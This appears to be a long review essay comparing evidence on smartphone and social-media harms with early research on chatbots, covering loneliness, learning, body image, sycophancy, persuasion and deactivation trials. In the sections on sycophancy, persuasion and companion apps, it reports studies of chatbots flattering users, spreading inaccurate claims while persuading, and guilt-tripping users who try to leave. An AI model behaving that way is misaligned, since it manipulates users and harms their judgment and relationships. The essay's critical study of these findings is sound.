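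Longitudinal studies of social media have had mixed results. *The longitudinal impact of social media use on adolescent mental health* (Plackett, Sheringham and Dykxhoorn, 2022) followed 3,228 young people in Britain. Those who used social media for seven or more hours a day at 12 or 13 had more mental health problems two years later than those who didn't use it, but adjusting for other differences between the groups weakened the link. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, which surveyed 1,195 Melbourne children every year, found a small but clearer link. Among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, about six more in every 100 had high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than an hour. The estimated risks were greatest at 12 and 13.

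The Melbourne team recruited children in 2012 and used data up to 2022, so part of the delay in learning about social media came from waiting for the children to grow up. Researchers who begin studying chatbots with today's eight-year-olds will face the same wait.

### Countries where young people did not become less happy

Young people have not become less happy everywhere they use social media heavily, as we would expect if heavy use made a generation unhappy. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) used the Gallup World Poll, in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, the average rating among under-25s fell by 0.86 points in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but it rose in 85 of the 136 countries examined.

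Their work is a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026). Among the ten regions it covers, young people's well-being fell both in absolute terms and relative to adults only in those four countries and Western Europe. In Latin America, social media use is heavy and young people are happy. In the Middle East and North Africa, 20% to 40% of users spend more than five hours a day on social media, and young people's well-being has not fallen.

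Within countries, heavy users still tend to be less satisfied than light users. The best evidence comes from PISA, an international survey that asked more than 270,000 school pupils aged about 15, in 47 countries, about social media and satisfaction with life. In Western Europe, girls who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower than girls who used it for less than an hour. The gap was about half as large for girls elsewhere. For boys it was nearly half a point in Western Europe and roughly zero in the other countries. Light users also reported higher well-being than teenagers who used no social media at all, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026). Well-being therefore first rises with use and then falls, which is another reason why a single straight-line correlation can mislead.

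These gaps are too small to explain the fall in the English-speaking countries. PISA has no life-satisfaction figures for the four countries where young people's ratings fell by 0.86 points, but girls in Western Europe, who show the largest gap, can serve as a stand-in. Their average would fall by that much only if nearly all of them went from less than an hour of use a day to more than seven, and one estimate puts adolescents' average at about two and a half hours. Helliwell and colleagues also conclude that stronger links between use and unhappiness in these countries do not account for the size of the drop.

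The report's editors nevertheless call heavy use an important part of the explanation. They could be right if most of the damage happens to whole groups, as Twenge argued in 2017 about displacement. But surveys of individuals can hardly test that claim, and it doesn't explain why Latin American teenagers would be spared.

The type of platform people use may matter more than how long they use it. In the Latin American data, people who used platforms built for keeping in touch tended to be happier, while heavy users of platforms that choose posts by algorithm tended to be less happy. The pattern was similar in the Middle East and North Africa, where the most troubling platforms were visual, passively used and full of influencers. One would expect harmful social comparison on such platforms.

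Other parts of teenagers' lives were more strongly linked to life satisfaction. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was four times as large as the gap between light and heavy users of social media. Across all 47 countries, it was six times as large. Phones might themselves weaken belonging at school, so the two are not entirely separate. Still, the country comparisons are strong evidence against the claim that social media makes young people unhappy wherever they use it heavily. They do not rule out harm that depends on the platform, the user and other conditions in the country.

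### Lonely people and companion chatbots

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. Such findings are hard to interpret. Teenagers join Instagram largely because their friends are on it, but many people try a companion chatbot because they feel alone. Chatbot users would probably be lonelier than other people even if the chatbots helped them, just as people who take painkillers have more headaches than people who don't.

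Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to find out whether loneliness or social use of chatbots came first. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Participants said how often they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions and seeking company. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that between 26% and 30% did so in any one survey.

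Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated four months later. More isolated people also tended to use chatbots more later on, so each seemed to increase the other. When they used a broader set of questions about social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots, but using chatbots did not predict a loss of connection.

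Dunn's explanation is that a general sense of connection changes slowly, so an effect would show up sooner in passing feelings of isolation. That is reasonable, but a chance result would also tend to appear on only one measure. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise caution. 979 participants, fewer than half, completed all four surveys.

Even when chatbot use comes before loneliness, something else, such as a breakup, could have caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events, and found that people did not use chatbots more after such events. This makes major events a less likely explanation for adults in general, but it doesn't rule out slower changes that nobody would report as an event, such as a group of friends that gradually stops meeting.

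*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026), a study of regular users, offered more direct evidence of displacement. It surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged with chatbots at the start tended to remain so. Those heavily engaged at the end spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

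The researchers interpret this as chatbots replacing human company, but the effect they estimate is tiny. Someone who used chatbots one SD more intensively than average spent 0.17 SD less time with people, and the estimated loss of well-being from that was about 0.02 SD. For comparison, 0.02 SD of men's height is between one and two millimetres. Because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, they cannot tell whether chatbots displaced company or people with less company used chatbots more.

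Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues corrected for differences between the two groups, but could do so only for those they had measured.

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based their main analysis on Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. The team, led from Aalto University in Finland, found 1,984 users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", their chatbot on the companion app Replika. It matched them with people who had posted similar things but discussed ChatGPT and its rivals, voice assistants such as Alexa, or no AI at all. The team then used software to search everyone's posts for signs of distress in the year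 before and the year after each Replika user first posted in a Replika forum.

Signs of loneliness were 63% to 106% higher among the Replika users, depending on the comparison group, and signs of suicidal thoughts were 28% to 52% higher. The absolute differences look much smaller, as they do for depression among heavy users of social media. The share of posts that the software classed as lonely rose by about half a percentage point more among Replika users than among the others.

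There are reasons to doubt that Replika caused the rise. The researchers knew when people first posted in a Replika forum but not when they first used the app, which might have been months earlier. Someone who joins a forum about companionship also has a new place to talk about being lonely. In February 2023, early in the study period, Replika's owner removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users wrote on Reddit that they felt they had lost a partner. Nothing similar happened to the comparison groups.

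Matching also relies on what people had written before, so it can pair two people with similar histories but can't account for one of them having been widowed last week. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the 18 users the team interviewed often turned to AI companions when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup.

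The same problem can make chatbots look better than they are. People who download a companion chatbot when they feel unusually low will probably feel better a month later whatever they do, but in a study that starts when they download it, their recovery would look like an effect of the chatbot. Random assignment deals with both errors. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare ways of talking to a chatbot.

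Surveys can still help researchers decide what to measure. Phone researchers spent years counting hours, a crude measure that treats a call to a grandmother the same as an argument between strangers. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked 114 adults why they used AI and, a year later, whether they had trouble controlling their use. Loneliness at the start did not predict trouble, but motives did. That link was explained mainly by using AI to manage feelings, and less by how often people used it. The sample is small, so the finding needs follow-up, but it suggests that hours of chatbot use would be a poor measure.

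Kelly's and Orben's papers appeared more than eleven years after the iPhone went on sale, while Folk and Dunn's appeared less than four years after ChatGPT's release. The research on AI has come much sooner, but its samples are smaller and its participants are more likely to have chosen the technology because they were already unhappy.

### When worry became common

Pew Research Center has asked American teenagers several times whether social media has a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on people their age. In 2018, 24% said mostly negative and 31% said mostly positive. The negative share rose to 32% in 2022 and 48% in the autumn of 2024, so it was still below half about ten years after most American teenagers had a smartphone.

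Only 14% of the teenagers surveyed in 2024 said social media had a mostly negative effect on them personally. Some of them may have been watching friends suffer, and others may have been repeating what adults say about their generation. Among parents and teenagers who were concerned about teenagers' mental health, 44% of parents named social media as what hurt it most, twice the share of teenagers who did.

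The clearest evidence of worry among US adults in general is Pew's poll of July 2020, in which 64% said that social media had a mostly negative effect on the country. This view may have spread some years earlier. By 2020, about seven in ten US adults used social media.

Concern about AI became common much earlier in its adoption. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Pew began asking US adults whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. That year 37% were more concerned, and the share hardly changed until it passed half in August 2023. Fewer than one in five adults had tried ChatGPT by then, whereas surveys document a majority worried about social media only once most people were using it.

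That comparison overstates the public's foresight, because the AI question is not only about social harms. More than a third of adults were already worried about AI before any chatbot was popular. A better test is Pew's June 2025 question about whether AI would change people's ability to form meaningful relationships. Half of US adults expected AI to make it worse, and 5% expected an improvement. About a third of adults had used ChatGPT by then. By contrast, people who thought in 2020 that social media was bad for the country seldom gave loneliness as the reason.

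Worry about this harm did come earlier for AI, and it came before most of the evidence. Kelly's and Orben's papers on social media were already a year and a half old when Pew polled adults in 2020, but half of Americans told Pew that AI would damage relationships before Folk and Dunn had published their findings. Many of those respondents had spent a decade hearing about what phones do to teenagers, and they may have expected the next technology to do the same.

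## Laboratory experiments on attention, conversation, self-image and persuasion

Laboratory experiments avoid the main weakness of surveys because the researchers decide who gets the phone or the chatbot. But each experiment tests only a small part of a harm, such as the effect of a phone lying on a desk or of a single conversation with a chatbot. Several well-known results about phones shrank or vanished when other teams repeated the experiments, and few of the early results about AI have been retested yet.

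### Phones and conversation

The first experiments on conversation used a phone that nobody touched. Przybylski and Weinstein (2012), in *Can you connect with me now?*, had pairs of strangers talk for ten minutes in a private booth. Some pairs had a plain mobile phone on a nearby desk, just outside their direct view, and the others had a pocket notebook there instead. In the first experiment, 37 pairs discussed an interesting event from the past month, and those near the phone felt less close to each other afterwards. In the second, 34 pairs discussed either plastic holiday trees or the most meaningful events of their past year. People near the phone trusted their partner less and felt less understood when the topic was meaningful, but the phone made no difference when they talked about trees.

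This seemed to confirm Turkle's worry about conversation, but the effects, roughly 1 SD in the first experiment and 0.85 SD in the second, were implausibly large for an object that participants barely noticed. The samples were also small, with only eight or nine pairs in each of the second experiment's four conditions.

Linares and Sellier (2021), in *How bad is the mere presence of a phone?*, repeated the first experiment closely with 356 people in 136 groups of two or three. They found no effect on any measure of the relationship in either of two studies. Pairs near the phone rated their relationship slightly higher, at 5.26 against 5.09, a difference that chance could easily explain. The phone in their studies was a smartphone, and they collected their data in 2018, so people may have got used to phones by then. Their paper also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. In the first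 study, they asked groups to design a toy, and judges rated the toys designed by groups of three near a phone as more suitable for children. That result came from only 14 groups, and it disappeared when Linares and Sellier tried again with 70.

*Two Meta-Analyses of Mobile Phone Use and Presence* (Courtright and Caplan, 2020) had already pooled six earlier studies of unused phones, including the original two. The average correlation between a phone's presence and people's ratings of the conversation or their partner was −0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Six studies are too few to rule out an effect. However, the two original experiments found the two largest effects, and the other four average about −0.08.

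The evidence is stronger when people use their phones. In the 37 studies of phone use that Courtright and Caplan pooled, the average correlation was −0.35. Many of those were surveys, though, and partners may well reach for a phone because they are already bored or unhappy. The best randomised test, *Smartphone use undermines enjoyment of face-to-face social interactions*, found a smaller effect. Dwyer, Kushlev and Dunn invited 304 people to eat at a café in Vancouver in groups of three to five friends or relatives. Some groups kept their phones on the table with the ringer or vibration on, supposedly to receive a survey question by text. The others silenced their phones and put them in a container. Video recordings showed that people with phones on the table used them for 11% of the meal, compared with 1% for the others.

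Diners with phones enjoyed the meal less (4.98 against 5.36 on a seven-point scale) and felt more distracted. Averaged over all eight outcomes, the harm was about 0.3 standard deviations. Dwyer and colleagues planned to check the data three times, so they set a strict significance threshold in advance, and only the difference in enjoyment met it. They had expected phones to relieve boredom, but the diners with phones were if anything more bored. Both groups felt about equally close to their companions. A phone at dinner seems to make the meal a little less fun, a much milder harm than the loss of trust and empathy that Przybylski and Weinstein reported.

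Other people's phone use seems to bother us as well. In an experiment described in *The Effects of Mobile Device Use and Presence*, participants talked to someone secretly working with the researchers. They reacted badly when that person used a phone, whether or not something external had prompted it. An unused device again made no difference.

For AI, researchers have mostly studied the chatbot as a conversation partner. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. The improvement was about as large as after talking to another person, and larger than after watching YouTube videos. This is good evidence that a chatbot can relieve loneliness briefly. It can't show whether chatbots displace time with friends, because the researchers assigned the activities instead of letting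 participants choose between a chatbot and a friend.

### The "brain drain" experiments

The best-known experiments on phones and attention also study phones that are not in use. Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Drain*, proposed that people spend mental effort ignoring their own phone and so have less left for the task in front of them. In the first experiment, 520 students silenced their phones and left them face down on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. They then took two tests. One measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, by having them remember letters while solving sums. The other measured reasoning by having them complete abstract patterns.

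Students whose phones were in another room did best, and those with phones on the desk did worst. Those with phones in a pocket or bag fell in between, but their results did not clearly differ from either group's. About three-quarters of the students said the phone's location had not affected their performance at all. When asked how often they had thought about their phone, they most often answered "not at all".

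A second experiment with 275 students repeated the memory test and found a difference of about 0.4 SD between students whose phones were on the desk and those whose phones were in another room. Students who relied on their phones most were the most affected. Switching the phone off made no difference, which suggests that notifications weren't the cause. The researchers told students in the desk group to bring their phones for use in a later study, which gave them a reason to keep the phone in mind and could have exaggerated the effect.

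*Reexamining the "brain drain" effect* (Ruiz Pardo and Minda, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the same tasks and conditions, and found that the phone's location made no difference to memory or sustained attention. By then the idea had inspired dozens of other studies, which researchers began to pool. *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions* (Hartanto, Lua and colleagues) combined 33 studies of 4,368 people and found an average effect of −0.02 SD, which is effectively zero. *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?* (Parry, 2024) analysed each mental ability separately and found a significant effect only on working memory.

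These two results are compatible, because an effect on one ability can disappear in an average over many. Parry's estimate for working memory was −0.20 SD, about half of what Ward and colleagues found in their second experiment. Ward told Scientific American that Parry's work supported the idea that phones interfere with working memory more than with other abilities, which is a fair reading but a much narrower claim than the one that made the experiments famous.

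Even the smaller effect is uncertain, because most of the studies were too small to measure it. A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people:

people in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in SD)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD requires about 400 people in each group, but most of the studies Parry examined had between 20 and 50 people in total. With 25 in each group, a difference must reach about 0.57 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2 SD, a study of that size will usually miss it, and a significant result will exaggerate it almost threefold. Because journals prefer positive results, the first findings the public hears about are often exaggerated.

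Campaigners have nevertheless cited this research in favour of phone-free schools. *Does the mere presence of smartphones impact cognition* (le Roux and Parry, 2025) reports two experiments in ordinary classrooms in South Africa, in which 195 boys and 115 girls solved pattern puzzles. Boys with phones on their desks solved 12.95 out of 20 on average, and boys with phones in their bags solved 12.38, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Neither experiment gave clear evidence that a phone on the desk does harm. Schools may still have good reasons to take phones away, since pupils who have them can use them.

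### Thinking with a chatbot

Experiments on AI and thinking test cognitive offloading rather than distraction. The most useful so far took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 pupils practise maths problems in class and then sit an exam without help. One group practised with a chatbot built on GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time, and could ask it anything. A second group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. The third had no chatbot.

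KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that, during practice, pupils with an unrestricted chatbot solved 48% more problems than pupils without one, and pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127% more. On the exam, the unrestricted group scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without a chatbot, and the group given hints did about as well as them.

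Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch", asking for answers instead of making the effort that would have taught them. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that he had not expected AI to harm learning. The results for the hint-giving version are encouraging for chatbot design, but a school might easily misread them, because pupils more than doubled their practice scores yet learned no more than they would have with a textbook.

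The chatbot in this experiment often gave wrong answers, which may have taught some pupils wrong methods. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would remove one source of harm but also make copying the answer more tempting.

A much smaller experiment received more press attention. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, in three sessions over several months. Scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

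The failure to quote is easy to believe, because people remember little of a text they didn't compose. The brain recordings are harder to interpret, because weaker connectivity may only mean that the task took less effort, as adding up a bill does with a calculator. The researchers also suggested that a "cognitive debt" builds up with use, based on a fourth session in which nine people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Nine is far too few to establish lasting harm.

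Two follow-ups in 2026 tested the same question more directly. In one, Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. People who asked it to explain ideas tended to score well, while those who had it write their code scored badly. Anthropic is an AI company that sells assistants for programmers, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

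*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports experiments by Grace Liu and colleagues with more than 1,200 people on tasks such as maths problems and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Annoyance at losing a tool halfway through may explain part of this. Still, the three teams studied different people and tasks, and all found that help which improves people's work can reduce what they can do alone.

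### Retouched photographs

Most experiments on self-image concern the pictures people see on social media, not the phone itself. In *Picture Perfect* (2018), Mariska Kleemans of Radboud University and colleagues showed Instagram-style selfies to 144 Dutch girls aged 14 to 18. Half saw the original photographs, and the rest saw versions in which the researchers had smoothed the skin and slimmed the bodies. Girls who saw the retouched versions were less satisfied with their bodies afterwards, especially those who often compared themselves with others.

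Both groups saw pictures of the same people, so the difference between the groups must come from the retouching. The girls preferred the retouched pictures. They noticed filters but did not recognise that the bodies had been reshaped, so they could hardly discount the reshaping.

Other experiments give similar results. A 2021 meta-analysis by Madelaine de Valle and colleagues found that idealised images on social media moderately worsened body image on average, at least in the short term. Researchers had reported much the same about fashion magazines decades earlier, which makes the finding more credible than the one about an unused phone, but less specific to phones. However, a feed can show many more such images in a day than a magazine, including some of classmates.

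No body of experiments yet shows how much AI-generated images add to the harm that retouched photographs already do. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that participants could not distinguish AI-generated faces from photographs better than chance, and rated the generated faces as slightly more trustworthy. If girls feel worse after seeing a retouched body that they take for real, a generated one would probably have the same effect. But that is an inference from older experiments, and a label such as "made with AI" might change how people compare themselves.

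### Chatbots that take the user's side

The experiments on sycophancy are much better. Myra Cheng of Stanford and colleagues began by measuring how common it is, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They gave 11 AI models descriptions of things people had done and found that the models endorsed the behaviour about 50% more often than human respondents did. Some descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in about half the cases where the forum's readers had decided against the writer.

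Cheng's team then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a conflict and an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to agree with them or not. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

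That last finding explains why companies might struggle to fix the problem. A firm that trains its model on users' ratings will tend to teach it to flatter them. Harris described a similar situation at Google in 2013, where a company that stops exploiting a profitable weakness in its users loses them to its rivals.

The experiment compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, not with a friend. Friends also take our side, often after hearing only our account. The experiment also measured what people said minutes later they would do, not whether they apologised. Even so, the finding is relevant to the loss of human contact as well as to self-image, because it concerns users' relationships with other people, and someone who stops apologising may end up with fewer friends.

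### Facebook's feed and Cambridge Analytica

The largest early experiment on manipulation took place on Facebook. For one week in January 2012, Facebook researcher Adam Kramer and two colleagues from Cornell University altered the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. They hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The pattern reversed for people who saw fewer negative posts.

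*Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* caused an outcry when it appeared in June 2014, mainly because nobody had asked the users for consent. The journal published a statement of concern about this. The study showed that Facebook could influence what its users wrote, but the effect was tiny, at most 0.02 SD. The experiment measured only the words people typed, and someone may write more gloomily to suit the mood of their friends without feeling any worse.

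Public anger about manipulation grew further in March 2018 with the Cambridge Analytica affair. Four years earlier, the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan had paid people to take a personality test through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The consultancy's chief executive claimed to have a model that predicted the personality of every adult in the United States. This implied that an anxious voter and an outgoing one would each see the advert most likely to sway them.

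The breach of privacy was real, and US regulators fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. The evidence that the method is as powerful as claimed is much weaker. The best support is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), in which Sandra Matz and colleagues showed Facebook users adverts that did or did not match their personality, as judged from the pages they liked. Matching raised clicks by up to 40% and purchases by up to 50%.

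Those percentages apply to very small numbers. In the experiment on beauty products, about 3.1 million people saw an advert and 390 bought something, or about one in 8,000. Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out that Facebook's software chooses which users see each advert, so the groups may have differed in more than whether the advert matched them. Votes are also harder to change than purchases of beauty products. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mailings, in US general elections and estimated that its average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero.

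Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political targeting more directly in 2023. They measured which messages worked best on which kinds of people, then gave each new participant the message expected to work best on them. In the most favourable case, these messages were about 70% more persuasive than the alternatives. But targeting on more than one characteristic gave no further gain, and the advantage was clear on only one of the two policies they studied. A campaign could get most of the benefit by knowing a voter's party, and American campaigns had that information long before Facebook.

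### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot that could talk privately with every voter might fulfil Cambridge Analytica's promise. Kobi Hackenburg of the UK's AI Security Institute and colleagues tested how well chatbots persuade people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, typically for about nine minutes. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

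A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed people's opinions about 40% more than a short persuasive text written by the same model. More than a third of the change remained a month later, which is unusual in research on persuasion, where effects often fade within days.

Hackenburg's team also compared what made the models persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than one point on the scale. Training a model to persuade and instructing it to fill its arguments with facts and evidence each had a much larger effect. The most persuasive version moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 if they had disagreed at the start. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, and about three in ten of this version's factual claims were inaccurate.

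In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues got a different result on personal information. They had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and the model was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent only when it knew facts such as the participant's age and politics. Hackenburg's sample was more than 80 times as large, so its estimate deserves more weight, though the two tasks also differed. On current evidence, a chatbot changes minds mostly by quickly supplying many relevant claims, some of them false, rather than by using personal information, as is commonly feared. It can therefore persuade people it knows nothing about.

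Similar effects appear in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to chatbots that favoured one of the candidates, in a study published in *Nature*. The chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the same method moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

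These effects are much stronger than any that researchers found for psychological targeting on Facebook. However, participants had agreed to spend several minutes on a political conversation, usually for money. An ordinary voter can close the window, and few people seek out an AI that disagrees with them. The danger is greater if the persuasion comes from an assistant that people already use every day for other things.

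Some companion apps try to stop users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes that users sent to six popular apps. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot answered with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. One app, designed to support well-being, never did this, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way.

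The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. People who received a manipulative reply sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as those who received a neutral one. The extra conversation was still short, because people who received a neutral reply sent almost no further messages. Some stayed out of curiosity and others to argue, but not because they were enjoying themselves. Many felt manipulated, and the neediest replies made them more likely to say they would leave the app for good.

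Regular users may be much more attached to a chatbot than experiment participants who have just met it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that fluent language gives people the impression of a mind behind it, even when they know they are talking to software. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" their companion by deleting it. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people may find such relationships hard to end because nothing brings them to a natural close. If they are right, experiments with first-time users underestimate the effect of a chatbot's needy goodbye on the people most exposed to it.

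### From minutes to years

A single session cannot show whether an effect that lasts an hour will fade, stay the same or build up with repetition. Experiments lasting minutes had found that fashion magazines make girls less satisfied with their bodies. In 2001 Eric Stice and colleagues reported an experiment in which they gave randomly chosen teenage girls a 15-month subscription to one. The subscription had no lasting effect on the average girl, but it did harm girls who were already unhappy with their bodies or lacked support from family and friends.

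A small harm can grow or shrink over time. A pupil who loses ten marks on one topic may fall further behind if next year's maths depends on it. But pupils may also learn to use a chatbot more sensibly once they have failed an exam. Bastani's experiment covered a few lessons, so we cannot tell from it which is more common.

Failed replications of phone research offer a simple way to judge the AI results, by the smallest effect each study could reliably detect. Rearranging the formula for sample size gives this effect, in standard deviations, as 4 divided by the square root of the number of people in each group.

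| Experiment | People in each group | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Przybylski and Weinstein, first experiment | about 18 pairs | 0.9 SD |
| Ward and colleagues, second experiment | about 92 | 0.4 SD |
| Kleemans and colleagues | 72 | 0.5 SD |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 18 | 0.9 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | 26 | 0.8 SD |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | about 400 | 0.2 SD |

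The essay-writing experiment is as small as the one on phones and conversation that failed to replicate, and its brain recordings deserve about as much trust. Shen and Tamkin's result, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, is close to the smallest their study could detect, as Ward's was, so the true effect is probably smaller. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the larger experiments by Bastani's and Liu's teams found effects in the same direction. The studies of sycophancy and political persuasion had samples large enough to measure modest effects, and at least two teams have found that chatbots can change political opinions.

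Replication was slow for phones. FORRT's *Can you connect with me now?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat Przybylski and Weinstein's work, published in 2018, six years after the original, and in 2021. Even a fast replication of a chatbot experiment has an added problem, because the models change. A team that repeated the Turkish experiment today would have to choose between GPT-4, which few pupils would now use, and a newer model that makes fewer mistakes. If the result differed, the team could not easily tell whether the original finding was a fluke or the chatbot had changed.

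## Field experiments that remove or assign the technology for weeks

An experiment that lasts weeks can show whether an effect persists beyond the first day. Phone researchers have mostly asked people to give up something they already used, usually Facebook. AI researchers began by giving people a chatbot, and a large trial that took AI away came out only in November 2026. Leaving social media makes people slightly happier on average. A few minutes a day with a chatbot makes little measurable difference, but users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became a little less lonely.

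### How a deactivation experiment works

Researchers recruit regular users who are willing to give up a technology for a set payment. They survey those who give it up and those who keep using it, before and after the break. The effect is the difference between the groups at the end, usually adjusted for how each person felt at the start.

Few people would quit Facebook for a study without being paid, but the payment affects who takes part. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial of this kind, which academics and Meta employees ran together before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 673,388 clicked on the invitation. About 43,000 agreed to leave Facebook for $25 a week and completed a first survey, and the main analysis included 19,857 of them.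 The results apply to people willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week, who may be the users who get the least from it.

Some participants log back in, so researchers have to check. Several earlier trials took people's word for it, but Meta could see who used its platforms. On a typical day, about 90% of the comparison group used the platform they were in the trial for, against 15% to 20% of the group that stood to earn $150 by staying away for six weeks. Researchers can correct for this:

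effect of staying away completely = difference between the groups ÷ share of normal use that the payment removed

In the Facebook trial, the payment cut normal use by about 87%. A difference of 0.052 SD between the groups would therefore imply that giving up Facebook entirely has an effect of 0.052 ÷ 0.87, or 0.060 SD. This correction assumes that the offer of money affected mood only by keeping people off Facebook.

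A harder problem is that participants know which group they are in. A drug trial can hide this with a placebo, but there is no placebo for Facebook. People who have read that Facebook makes users miserable may feel better without it simply because they expect to. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by paying the comparison group to leave too, for the first of the six weeks. Both groups then knew that they were in a study about leaving, and both had an incentive to stay in it. But this means the trial measures only the effect of the other five weeks, because any lasting benefit of the first week would appear in both groups and cancel out.

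### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Much of this design came from a smaller trial before the 2018 midterm elections, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020). The researchers paid people about $100 to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and analysed data from 1,637 participants. Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online overall, more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. Their well-being rose by 0.09 SD. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved, but loneliness did not clearly change.

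People who left Facebook knew less about the news, but their political views also became less polarised. Many continued to use Facebook less after the payments stopped. They also asked for less money to give it up again, which suggests that some had valued it partly out of habit.

The 2020 trial had far more participants and found smaller effects. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain. The team tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and after they adjusted for that number, the Instagram result did not meet the threshold they had set in advance.

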